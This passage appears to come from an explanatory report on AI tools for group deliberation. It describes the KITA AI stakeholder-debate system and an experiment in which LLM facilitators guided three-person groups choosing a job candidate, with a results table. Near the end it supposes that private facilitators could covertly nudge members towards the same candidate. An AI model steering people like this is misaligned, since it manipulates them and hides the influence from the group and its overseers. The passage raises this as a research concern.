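The safeguards so far are meant to improve a consensus statement. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) present a system that can instead report, as its result, that participants did not agree. They designed it around needs that United Nations officials had described to the United Nations University.

A model first lists the kinds of people with a stake in a policy and gives each a background and a set of values. AI agents then play these people in a structured debate where every objection must quote the argument it disputes. Finally, the software assesses the resulting proposals under several value systems, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. For the congestion charge, the report might show that the agents playing carers never agreed with those playing bus passengers, and give each side's reasons.

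This removes the need to produce one statement, but the rules of the debate still affect what looks like agreement. An agent that doesn't answer an objection concedes the point, so apparent agreement could come from a model's failure to reply. The choice of characters matters even more because, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues recognise, no later step can recover a perspective that was left out. For example, if the model doesn't include a character who works nights, no agent will object on behalf of night workers.

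No residents take part in the debate, and the researchers warn against treating its results as a public consultation. They have run the system on new policies and on reconstructions of past debates, but give no figures for how well it identified real disagreements. The council could use it before a consultation to look for possible objections, then ask residents whether they share them.

### Helping a group to question its own agreement

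It is hard to show that a consensus on a policy question is false, but easier when the task has a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the job-candidate experiment from November 2026, each member of the 138 three-person groups saw six facts about every candidate, four of which the whole group shared and two of which only that member had. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group had to pool its facts to identify the best one.

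Some groups shared an AI facilitator that wrote to everyone, while in others each member had a private one. Both kinds summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. Neither had access to the facts about the candidates, so they could not simply point to the right answer.

Both arrangements equally increased the number of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate, but only the shared facilitator significantly increased the number of private facts that members revealed about that candidate. The clearest effect of the private facilitators was to cut the repetition of facts that everyone already had to about half the rate in groups without AI, after the researchers allowed for the length and breadth of the discussion.

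The AI also made groups more likely to agree, whether or not they were right. The paper gives the odds of a unanimous vote, not the number of unanimous groups, but the odds and their margins of error imply the following results for the 46 groups in each condition.

| Result | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
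| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Most of the additional agreement was correct. But unanimity was hardly a better sign of a good decision, since unanimous groups were right about 70% of the time with AI and 65% without it. The AI was supposed to challenge hasty agreement, but the number of groups that agreed on the wrong candidate did not fall. It may have risen slightly, though a difference of three or four groups could easily be due to chance. Because the facilitators used all three techniques, the experiment can't show whether arguing for an alternative helped by itself.

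Participants rated the shared facilitator more highly, and some with private facilitators disliked that each member received different messages. Private messages could also make steering harder to detect. If two members' facilitators nudged them towards the same candidate, the third member would see only that they agreed.

These groups could settle their disagreement by finding a missing fact, but residents discussing the congestion charge could share everything they know and still disagree about who should pay.
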